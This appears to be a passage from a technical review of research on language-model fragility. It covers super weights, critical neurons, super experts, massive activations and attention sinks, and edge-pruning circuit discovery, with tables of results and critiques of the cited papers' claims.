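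Experts come closest to being separable units, since the router sends different tokens to different experts. Even so, He and colleagues found that removing neurons from every expert usually worked better than removing whole experts. The intact Qwen1.5-MoE had an average score of 61.2%. With 60% of its expert weights left, it scored 55.9% when neurons were removed from every expert, compared with 48.0% for the best method that removed whole experts. With 30% left, the scores were 41.9% and 21.1%. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, removing neurons was better with 30% left but slightly worse with 60%. The best results in both models came from keeping a few important experts whole and removing neurons from the rest.

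## Single weights whose removal breaks a model

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-7B could no longer write sensible text after they set a single weight to zero. They call this weight a super weight. Removing one weight from a model with billions would normally be expected to make no measurable difference.

The table gives average accuracy over seven tasks, along with one of them, LAMBADA, where guessing scores about zero.

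| Llama-7B | Average accuracy (%) | LAMBADA (%) | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11 | 73.51 | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.14 | 0.52 | 1,211 | 764 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.22 | 69.88 | 6.08 | 7.57 |

The last row is a control for size. It deletes the 7,000 largest weights other than the super weight, some of which are larger than the super weight. Deleting them all raises the loss on WikiText by 0.07 nats, while deleting the super weight alone raises it by 5.36.

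Yu and colleagues slightly overstate the damage. They write in their abstract that perplexity rises by three orders of magnitude, but it rises 214-fold, which is a little over two. They also say that accuracy falls to the level of guessing, which they estimate would average around 30%, but the damaged model still scores 39.4% on SciQ, where guessing would give 25%.

Removing the super weight makes the model more likely to predict punctuation and common function words. On 500 LAMBADA passages, "the" became about twice as likely, a full stop five times as likely and a comma ten times as likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its most likely prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

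Yu and colleagues also tried making the weight larger. The best setting raised Llama-7B's average accuracy from 70.12% to 70.51% and raised three other models' averages by 0.1 points or less. They chose the setting using the same tests they report, so these gains may be due to chance.

Llama-7B can still work after one-shot pruning removes half its weights, even though removing the super weight alone breaks it, because the usual pruning rules keep that weight. It is large, so magnitude pruning reaches it late, and it receives a very large input, so Wanda ranks it higher still. Deleting half the weights at random would remove it in half of all attempts.

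### How the search works

Instead of testing every weight, Yu and colleagues look for a side effect. A super weight helps to create a massive activation, a number in the residual stream far larger than the rest. It sits in the down projection. If x lists the neurons' outputs and y the block's output, then

y_j = W_j1 x_1 + W_j2 x_2 + … + W_jf x_f

If neuron k has a huge output and the weight W_jk is also large, their product swamps all the other terms, and y_j ≈ W_jk x_k. The position of the spike in the input then gives k, the position of the spike in the output gives j, and together they identify one weight. The search has four steps:

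1. Run the model on a single prompt and record the largest input and the largest output of the down projection in every layer.
2. Find a layer where both have a spike.
3. Read off the two positions and set the weight that connects them to zero.
4. Repeat until the largest activations have mostly disappeared.

In Llama-7B, both spikes appear in layer 2 (the third, since numbering starts at zero). The weight there connects neuron 7,003 to position 3,968 of the residual stream. Deleting it shrinks the massive activation by 75%. Restoring the activation while keeping the weight at zero recovers about two fifths of the lost accuracy.

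This search can find only weights that produce spikes. A model might also depend on a weight that produces none, and nobody has tested billions of weights one by one to find out. With that limit, Yu and colleagues compiled a directory of super weights:

| Model | Super weights | Layers | Stream positions they write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-30B | 3 | 3 and 10 | 1 |
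| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OLMo-7B | 4 | 1, 2, 7 and 24 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 2 and 4 | 3 |

One of OLMo-7B's super weights is in layer 24 of 32, although Yu and colleagues say that super weights always sit in an early layer. Within each model except Phi-3-mini, all the super weights write to the same position in the stream. Phi-3-mini's six belong to two neurons, which both write to the same three positions. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B have their super weights in the same places as the originals, so instruction tuning does not seem to move them.

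### The replication

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, deleted a few weights from each of ten models. In five models they deleted the weights at coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues, and in the other five they deleted the two largest weights they found.

| Model | Weights deleted | Chosen by | WikiText perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) |
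|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Coordinates | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Coordinates | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Coordinates | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Coordinates | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | Coordinates | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | Size | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3 → 82.2 |
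| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Size | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5 → 74.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | Size | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3 → 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | Size | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8 → 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | Size | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9 → 85.8 |

Deleting a handful of weights can ruin a model, as the first five models show. How damaged OLMo-7B appears depends heavily on the test. Its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but it still answered 60.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Subramanian and colleagues deleted only two of OLMo-7B's four listed super weights, so deleting all four might do more harm.

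They conclude that the damage does not occur in all language models, but the other five models are weak evidence for this, since the results show only that their two largest weights are dispensable. Yu and colleagues had already shown that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, since Llama-7B could lose 7,000 of its largest weights with little harm. A proper test would search the five models for matching spikes.

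The source of the coordinates for Llama-3-8B is unclear. The directory by Yu and colleagues contains no Llama 3 model, and neither does the version in the summary published by Apple, where most of the team worked. The coordinates may come from the code released with the paper, but the published lists can't confirm this. Deleting those three weights still left Llama-3-8B performing at chance, so the model clearly relied on them.

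Yu and colleagues searched with a single prompt, so the spikes they found might have been peculiar to that text. Subramanian and colleagues therefore ran 1,000 WikiText passages through OLMo-1B. Nine weights, in layers 1 to 12, produced the largest spikes on every passage. The directory lists only two super weights for this model, both in layer 1. So a weight can produce a large spike on every passage without being a known super weight, and only deleting the other weights can show whether the model needs them.

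Other weights can be trained to take over much of a super weight's function. The blog post *Superweight Surgery* reports that deleting one of OLMo-1B's two super weights raised perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884. Training a small patch then recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The patch spread the correction over other weights rather than just recreating the missing one.

### Training only the important weights

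If a model depends so heavily on a few weights, adjusting only those weights might be an efficient way to teach it something new. Subramanian and colleagues tested this by training selected weights on the practice questions of ARC-Easy and freezing the rest. They also tried LoRA, which trains small matrices whose product adjusts every weight in a larger matrix. The table shows the results for OLMo-1B.

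| What they trained | Numbers trained | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65 |
| Top-ranked "super weights" | 100 | 25.30 |
| Top-ranked "super weights" | 4,096 | 26.30 |
| The same 4,096 and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.59 |
| Random positions in the down projections | 4,096 | 64.18 |
| LoRA on the down projections | 1.31 million | 68.77 |

Training OLMo-1B's top-ranked weights reduced the model to guessing, while training the same number of random weights in the same matrices improved it. Training OLMo-7B's top-ranked weights also lowered its accuracy to about 26%. The random control was run only once, and only on OLMo-1B, but the 38-point gap is too large to be an ordinary fluctuation.

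The label "super weights" is misleading here. The directory lists only two for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 4,096 weights must be something else. The paper describes the selection in one place as a ranking by size and in another as the coordinates found from spikes. Only a ranking could supply thousands of positions, so the experiment mostly shows the effect of training a model's largest weights.

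Subramanian and colleagues suggest that changing these weights in isolation breaks their relationship with the frozen weights around them. They also propose a feedback loop in which large weights produce large activations, large gradients and ever larger changes. Isolation alone cannot be the cause, because changing the random weights in isolation did no harm.

The learning rate may have contributed to the collapse. All the runs used the same one, and their optimiser moves each trained weight by a roughly similar amount per step. If a weight has a huge input, even a small step can greatly change the output. The selected weights changed by 8% on average and by up to 31%, so a much lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse. Even so, the random control shows that a model can learn a task without adjusting the weights whose removal would damage it most. This fits the reinforcement-learning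 experiments in which a random 1% of the weights was enough.

### Critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest group of neurons whose removal breaks a model. They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activity changed. Then they switched off the top-ranked neuron, the top two, and so on, until perplexity on a 30-token passage rose at least tenfold.

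They did this for 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and needed between 3 and 45 neurons. The table shows some of these models, with perplexity measured on WikiText. All except Gemma-7B and the DeepSeek model are tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Neurons switched off | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 → 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 → 22,400 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.74 → 1.6 million |
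| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 → 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.37 → 401 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 → 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 → 101 |

Gemma-7B's perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude. The abstract gives this figure when describing the collapse of a 72-billion-weight model, but the perplexity of that model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose about 2,200-fold, which is still enough to ruin it. Qwen2.5-32B is more robust, since switching off as many as 1,000 neurons did not raise its perplexity a hundredfold on the test passage.

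Three of the largest models scored zero on seven further tests after losing their critical neurons. Some of these tests were multiple-choice, where random answers would score above zero, so the models had stopped giving usable answers. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, replied to simple questions with a row of slashes.

#### What counts as a neuron

Qin and colleagues say that Qwen2.5-72B has over 1.1 billion neurons, far more than the usual meaning of the word allows, but they never define the term. For Llama-3-8B they report 5 critical neurons and a rate of 2.21 in 100 million, which implies a total of about 226 million. Liu and colleagues count only 835,584 feed-forward outputs in all of Llama-2-7B, a model of similar size. Counting each of those outputs again for every token in the 30-token passage would give only 25 million. The percentages Qin and colleagues report therefore mean little,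 and the absolute numbers of critical neurons are the better guide.

Most of the critical neurons are in the down projection. Qin and colleagues treat the gate, up and down matrices as having separate neurons, so a neuron is probably one output of a matrix. In the down projection, each output is one of the numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. Switching one off would have the same effect as deleting a whole row of weights, or 11,008 weights in Llama-7B. If this reading is right, switching off a critical neuron removes far more weights than deleting a super weight, although the row may well contain a super weight.

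#### Neurons that back each other up

In two small models, Qin and colleagues switched off every combination of the four critical neurons. The table shows the range of perplexities for each number of neurons switched off.

| Neurons switched off | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
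| All four | 1.6 million | 387,000 |

The four neurons act much like an OR gate, because any one of them can prevent the collapse. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them one at a time increases the loss by a total of 0.09 nats, while removing all four together increases it by 11.4 nats.

The findings on critical neurons also cast doubt on the replication's negative results. Deleting the two largest weights did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in Subramanian and colleagues' test, but the model broke when Qin and colleagues switched off 11 neurons. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B broke after losing four. These models therefore depend on small sets of neurons that ranking weights by size did not reveal. However, the two Llama models kept working after the loss of any one critical neuron, so they may have no single weight whose removal would break them.

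The number of neurons reported is only an upper limit on how many must be removed to break a model. Qin and colleagues removed neurons in a fixed ranked order, so removing a smaller group further down the list might do the same damage, and some of the 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B may be irrelevant. The ranking is stable. For one 70-billion-weight model, 16 passages in five languages all led to three critical neurons. Removing the seven found in Llama-3.3-70B also broke the earlier Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B.

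Shrinking or reversing the neurons' outputs did much less harm than setting them to zero. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the outputs of all seven neurons raised perplexity only from 5.54 to 6.09, though cutting them to 30% of their original size raised it to 2,194. Reversing their sign raised it to only 25.8, so the outputs' size appears to matter more than their sign.

Models that process images have similar weak points in their language component. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) broke LLaVA-1.5-7B by switching off four or five neurons. Breaking InstructBLIP took between 1,200 and 10,600, depending on the objects in the pictures. Lu and colleagues ranked the neurons by activity alone in LLaVA but by activity and gradient in InstructBLIP, which may explain part of the difference.

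### Super experts and super weights within them

One might expect a mixture-of-experts model to depend little on any single expert. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, nevertheless found a few experts that these models cannot lose. They call an expert a super expert if its down projection meets three conditions:

- its largest output is among the top 0.5% for all experts in the model
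- that output is more than a tenth of the largest one anywhere in the model
- the expert is in a layer where massive activations form

They then made the models skip these experts whenever the router chose them.

| Model | Super experts | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 70.2 → 55.0 | 89.6 → 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 60.3 → 43.9 | 37.8 → 9.8 |
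| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.8 → 49.4 | 57.3 → 24.3 |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen experts changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 points, even when Su and colleagues took them from the same layers. As with super weights, the location of super experts did not depend on the input text or change after instruction tuning.

The damage is worse when a model has to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 has ten super experts out of 15,677. Without them, its score on MATH-500 fell from 97.6% to 4.0%, and it solved none of the problems in two sets of competition mathematics. Yet its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. That is a rise in loss of 0.44 nats, about the same as when Wanda removes half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. Su and colleagues read the pruned models' answers to MATH-500 and found that nearly all repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

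These results are consistent with the finding that some models can lose half their experts, provided the pruning rule keeps the right ones. Removing half of Qwen3-30B's experts at random would keep all three super experts only about one time in eight.

An expert contains millions of weights, so a super expert need not contain a super weight. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a test by the company Ceramic, Wesel (2025) looked for single critical weights in several mixture-of-experts models. Wesel adapted the search for matching spikes, recording each expert separately. A weight became a candidate if the down projection's input and output both exceeded 50 at its position.

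Every model had candidate super weights, but deleting them stopped only Qwen3 from writing coherent text. Its three super weights lie in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Together those experts hold roughly 14 million weights, about 0.046% of the model's total, but deleting one weight in each was enough to break the model.

At ordinary settings, the damaged Qwen3 often ended its reply immediately, so Wesel made the word sampling more random. The model then produced strings of repeated symbols and fragments. It still scored above chance on a sample of 570 MMLU exam questions. That test compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the model could pick the right one without being able to write a sentence.

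Wesel also found that the choice of prompt can mislead the search. Some spikes appeared with Yu and colleagues' example prompt but not in an average over 100 varied prompts. In some cases, deleting the candidate weights left a spike in only the input or only the output, so the search could not identify another candidate. The source of the remaining spike may lie outside the down projection, so the other models might have critical weights that this method cannot find.

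If they really have none, training could be the reason. Developers usually penalise a mixture-of-experts model for using its experts unevenly. According to Wesel, Qwen3's developers applied this penalty over a much larger batch of text than the other models' developers did. This lets experts specialise more and may leave the model with fewer backups. Testing the idea would require training otherwise identical models with each version of the penalty, which Wesel considered too expensive.

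## How one weight comes to affect the whole network

A super weight multiplies the output of one neuron and adds the result to one dimension of the residual stream. In Llama-7B this happens in layer 2, and 29 more layers follow. Deleting the weight affects those layers through the massive activation that the weight helps to create.

### How the spike forms

A massive activation needs both a large down-projection weight and a large input to it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the input in Llama-2-7B. (They are a different team from the one behind Wanda.) In the neurons that produce the spike, the gate and up weights point in nearly the same direction, and the smooth function leaves the gate number almost unchanged. Multiplying the gate and up numbers therefore roughly squares the neuron's input, and the spike is approximately

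λ × (s · h)² = λ × d × cos²(angle between s and h)

Here h is the normalised stream, d is its width, s is a direction that triggers the spike, and λ is a gain that includes the large down-projection weight. With a width of 4,096, a token pointing in a random direction gives about λ on average, while a token with a cosine of 0.5 to s gives 1,024 times as much. The same weights can therefore produce very little output for most tokens and a huge value for a few. All the positions that spike share almost the same trigger direction, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

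The first token of a text almost always triggers the spike. It can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it regardless of the tokens that follow. In the early layers, these maps turn it towards s. When Sun and colleagues put each token in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary first, 31,887 of 32,000 produced a spike. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed in training. Full stops and line breaks can also produce spikes, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

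Normalisation can also contribute to the spike. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the spike in Qwen3-4B appears abruptly in layer 7. The normalisation before that layer's feed-forward block enlarges the first token far more than the others, and the block then amplifies it further.

Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the spike stays unless a block cancels it. In Llama-2-7B, the spike appears in layer 1, the layer where Yu and colleagues' directory lists the model's super weight. Most later blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller at the same positions. A block near the end of the network then cancels the spike by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) reports that the direction a layer stretches most predicts the sudden growth,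 and that a layer's negative eigenvalues explain the sudden decay.

### What normalisation does to the other values

Before a block reads the stream, the model divides each token's vector by its root mean square. A made-up example shows how a spike changes the result. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 entries, all of size 1 except for a single entry of 1,000. The divisor is then

√((4,095 × 1² + 1,000²) ÷ 4,096) = 15.7

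and every ordinary entry shrinks to 1 ÷ 15.7 = 0.064. The table also shows a spike 75% smaller, which is the reduction that Yu and colleagues measured after deleting Llama-7B's super weight.

| Spike in the stream | Divisor | Spike after normalisation | Other entries after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 63.9 | 0.064 |
| 250 | 4.0 | 62.0 | 0.248 |
| None (all entries 1) | 1.0 | – | 1.000 |

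The normalised spike hardly changes, because no normalised entry can exceed √4,096 = 64. The other entries become almost four times larger. Every block between the super weight and the point where the spike would normally disappear receives this altered vector, so deleting one weight disturbs nearly all later layers.

The model normalises each token separately, so this rescaling directly affects only the tokens that carry a spike. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) found the same effect in video generators, where erasing a token's spike strengthened what later blocks added to that token, while enlarging the spike weakened it. The change reaches the other tokens through attention.

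### From spikes to attention sinks

A large spike makes the first token's normalised vector almost the same in every text. In the example, the spike of 1,000 accounts for 99.6% of the vector's squared length, leaving 0.4% for everything specific to the token. With a spike of 250, that remainder rises to 6.1%.

The vector is almost constant, so the key that each attention head computes from it is too. In many heads, the queries of other tokens match this key better than they match ordinary keys. The first token then receives most of the attention and becomes an attention sink.

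A sink lets a head add very little to the stream. Attention weights must sum to 1, but the sink's value vector is small, so attention to it contributes almost nothing. Suppose ten ordinary tokens each have an attention score of 0 and the sink has a score of 5. The sink gets e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 10) = 94% of the attention, and the ordinary tokens share 6%. If the sink's score falls to 0, the ordinary tokens share 91%, and their contribution to the head's output grows about 14-fold. Changing the spike on one token can therefore change what the heads add to every later token.

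Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested whether spikes cause sinks. In Llama-3-8B, they removed one early feed-forward block's output for the first token only, leaving that token's attention output and all other tokens alone. Before the intervention, 85 to 100% of heads in the affected layers gave the first token at least 30% of their attention on average, and afterwards none did. The first token's vector also stayed within twice the length of the other tokens' vectors, instead of growing to about 100 times their length.

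In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, spikes build up over more than one layer, and removing a single stage of this buildup had only a partial effect. Models with several super weights may work similarly.

### Putting the spike back

The massive activation that a super weight produces explains only part of the weight's effect on the model. Yu and colleagues set Llama-7B's super weight to zero, then restored the activation at the layer where it first appears. Restoring it raised average accuracy from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering about 42% of the accuracy lost by removing the weight.

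Other measures recovered less. Restoring the spike lowered WikiText perplexity from 1,211 to 721, compared with 5.67 for the intact model, and so removed only a tenth of the increase in loss. Accuracy on LAMBADA reached 12.8%, against the intact model's 73.5%.

Even the 42% figure may be too high. On two of the seven tasks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the reported scores after restoration equal the intact model's to two decimal places, while scores on the other five remain far below. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. On the other five tasks, restoration recovered 31% of the lost accuracy.

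The experiment restored only the spike, but the super weight also multiplies its neuron's output for every other token. Losing those smaller contributions may account for some of the remaining damage.

The damaged models shifted towards common words such as "the". Across several models, the probability of other words fell to between a third and a half of its former value. Yu and colleagues conclude from this that super weights suppress common words. But a model that could no longer use the context properly would also favour common words, so the shift does not show that suppressing them is the super weight's specific function.

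### Training choices that create or remove spikes

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models of 7 billion weights from scratch to test whether a model could learn to work without a spike, which deleting one from a finished model cannot show. They usually trained on 100 billion tokens and changed one part of the design or training at a time.

| Change from the standard model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation |
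|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8 | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3 | 1,848 |
| No training on predictions with short contexts (under 1,024 tokens) | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| The same, but input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
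| A gate on each head that depends on the current token | 10.1 | 6.4 | 186 |

The largest activation ranges from 92 to 38,470 among models with perplexities of 10.0 or 10.1. Spike size is therefore largely unrelated to how well a model predicts text, and models without large spikes can predict it as well as ordinary ones.

Sinks don't require spikes either. The model with extra normalisation has almost as many sinks as the standard one, while the model with the largest spikes has few. This is compatible with Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' result. Removing the spikes from Llama-3-8B removes its sinks because that model learned to form sinks from spikes, but a model trained under other conditions can learn to form them another way.

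Spikes also appeared in a model with only attention blocks, where the largest activation reached 637, but they built up gradually over several layers. An ordinary feed-forward block can produce a spike in a single step, which is probably why a single weight can control so much.

The role of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, is less clear. When Sun and colleagues turned it off, spikes tripled in size, yet *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes their growth to weight decay.

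Other teams have trained models without large spikes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, changed the optimiser, the normalisation and the embeddings. Their 1.4-billion-weight model, trained on a trillion tokens, still concentrated attention on particular tokens but had no massive activations. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) likewise found strong attention sinks without large outliers. Some developers now design models to prevent these spikes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes normalising each block's output and shrinking the residual stream as more blocks add to it.

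### Outliers as a way to rescale

Spikes may still serve a purpose. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outliers work with normalisation to control the size of the other activations. These outliers include massive activations and what they call residual sinks, which are dimensions of the residual stream that hold large values for almost every token.

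Their best evidence is the learned scale by which the model multiplies each entry after normalisation. This scale is usually close to 1, but at position 304, a residual sink in one of their models, it falls as low as 0.004. The large value at that position raises the divisor, which shrinks the other entries, and the small scale then almost removes the large value itself. This suggests that the large value doesn't carry important information about the text.

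Qiu and colleagues also trained models with 2 billion weights on 120 billion tokens. Capping values in the residual stream at 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006 nats, and capping them at 100 made training fail. When they added a gate to attention, even a cap of 10 raised the final loss by only 0.003 nats.

They then added a second gate after each normalisation, so that the model could rescale its values directly. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss fell slightly. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion weights, the second gate raised average accuracy from 52.7% to 54.8%. The experiments support the claim that models benefit from some way to rescale, and use outliers when the design provides no better one. This is narrower than Qiu's claim, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, that outliers are "essential mechanisms" for rescaling.

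The two sets of training experiments gave different results for DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately, so one large entry cannot shrink the rest. It did no harm in Sun and colleagues' model but raised the loss by 0.25 nats in Qiu and colleagues'. The learning rate may explain the difference, though the models also differ in size. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a rate of 0.0043, but the plain DynamicTanh version trained successfully only at 0.0005. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for their standard model. Rescaling may mainly help a model train at high learning rates, and Sun and colleagues' experiment would not reveal that benefit because its rate was low.

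*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) adds evidence that spikes are useful. The study gave models of 160 million and 290 million weights a separate, protected part of the stream for producing their answers. Spikes formed again there, and pressure to keep that part sparse made them stronger. This shows that training readily recreates spikes, but not that models need them, since other designs prevent them with little or no drawback.

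Spikes may also help by weakening the gradients that build up during training, an explanation that *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* attributes to earlier work. If this is their main benefit, a finished model might depend on them only because its other weights developed around them.

### Do models without spikes lose their super weights?

A direct test would be to train matching models with and without spikes, then search both for single weights that break them. The closest available test is in *House of Cards*, where Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) removed a few neurons, rather than single weights, from trained models. They fed each model the special token that marks the start of a text and found the early layer where the spike forms. They then picked the neurons with the largest outputs in that layer and set their gate and up weights to zero.

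In Llama-3-8B, removing five neurons this way deleted 40,960 weights. Perplexity rose from 5.75 to 104.57, and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 73.0% to 39.4%. Perplexity also rose in Llama-3.1-405B, from 1.41 to 1,786.

Gemma-2 models hardly changed, even when Oh and colleagues deleted all the gate and up weights in the chosen layer. Like the model that Sun and colleagues trained with extra normalisation, these models normalise the output of every block. This limits the size of the values a block can add to the residual stream, which would explain why none of its neurons is critical.

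This is suggestive, but Gemma-2 differs from Llama in other ways, and a test of one layer cannot rule out critical weights elsewhere. Oh and colleagues also saw no attention sinks in Gemma-2, whereas 45% of heads had them in Sun and colleagues' model. The extra normalisation is therefore unlikely to explain all of Gemma-2's behaviour. Subramanian and colleagues deleted two large weights from Gemma-2 without harm, but this does not show that the model lacks critical weights, since a large weight is not necessarily critical.

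Another kind of outlier can be just as critical. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the value at one position in its stream is very large for every token, and that removing this value makes the model repeat itself whatever the prompt. The paper interprets the value as a constant that the network learned to rely on. Removing the largest value in Llama-3.1-8B's stream lowered accuracy only slightly, perhaps because several positions in that model have values of similar size.

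### Does the weight store something or set a scale?

Most of the evidence suggests that a super weight sets a scale and a fixed reference point that the later layers came to depend on during training, rather than storing essential information. A single 16-bit number can hold very little information, and the spike it helps to create is nearly the same for every text.

Oh and colleagues ran a reverse test that also fits. In the layer where Llama-3-8B's spike forms, they kept the gate and up weights of only the top five neurons and deleted those of all the others. Average accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 71.0%, so that block seems to be mainly useful for producing the spike. They conclude that pretraining concentrates on these few weights, but this goes too far, because the test left the rest of the network intact.

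A model can also learn to depend less on these neurons. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B by training small added components while randomly switching off the critical weights, less and less often as training went on. After ordinary fine-tuning, deleting the top three neurons lowered average accuracy from 76.1% to 40.3%. After fine-tuning with their method, the same deletion lowered it only from 76.4% to 72.7%, which shows that a short period of training can replace most of what the neurons provided. The benefit depended on the type of added component, and with LoRA, accuracy after the deletion was only 47.7%.

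The exact strength of the spike's influence is not critical either. Shi and colleagues weakened it by masking some of the entries that normalisation amplifies most, before those entries reached attention. Without further training, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average score over five tasks rose from 64.4% to 64.9%. The gain is small, but it shows that the model did not depend on the exact original vector.

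Qin and colleagues' experiment with critical neurons helps separate the effects of a spike's size and direction. Reversing a spike's sign leaves the divisor unchanged, because normalisation squares every entry. In Llama-3.3-70B, reversing the neurons' outputs did far less harm than setting them to zero, so preserving the size prevented most of the damage. The remaining damage suggests that direction matters too, as we would expect if attention heads use the spike as a fixed key.

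The main difficulty for this explanation is the restoration test, in which putting Llama-7B's spike back on its original token, with its original scale and direction, removed only a tenth of the increase in loss. To find out what else the super weight does, researchers could restore its contribution to one group of tokens at a time, starting with the full stops and line breaks that can also have spikes.

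## Finding the smallest subnetwork that performs one task

Most pruning experiments test the model as a whole. A researcher studying a single behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, can remove far more of it, because nothing else has to keep working. The goal is to find the smallest circuit that still performs the task when the rest of the model is ablated.

### Learning a mask for one task

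Mask learning freezes every weight and trains only the choice of which parts to keep. It minimises

task loss + λ × number of parts kept

where a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Voita and colleagues closed the gates on attention heads on the same principle, but without freezing the encoder. Circuit searches usually apply mean ablation to the removed parts. If a_i(x) is the part's normal output on text x and m_i is its mask value, then

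output of part i = m_i × a_i(x) + (1 − m_i) × average of a_i

A mask value can only be 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) solve this by giving each part an adjustable number between −1 and 1. The mask is 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise, but they treat this sharp step as a smooth curve when computing gradients. After training the mask, they search for how many parts to keep to reach a chosen task loss exactly.

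Learning a mask produces much smaller circuits than ranking parts by a gradient-based importance score. This is probably because training the mask selects the parts together, so it can keep one input of an OR gate and drop the other. An even smaller circuit may still exist.

### Connections in a model of 13 billion weights

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) put the mask on the connections between components. Each connection carries the output of one head or feed-forward block to one input of a later component. They asked CodeLlama-13B to evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False) and True", either with instructions alone or with three worked examples, and searched for a circuit in each setting.

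| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy with instructions (%) | Accuracy with examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00 | 89.25 |
| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25 | 74.50 |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75 | 87.25 |
| Connections in both circuits | 653 | 72.50 | 68.25 |

Each circuit leaves out more than 99.96% of the connections, yet its accuracy is within three points of the full model's in the setting where the researchers found it. Each circuit still gives a different answer from the full model on about one prompt in ten.

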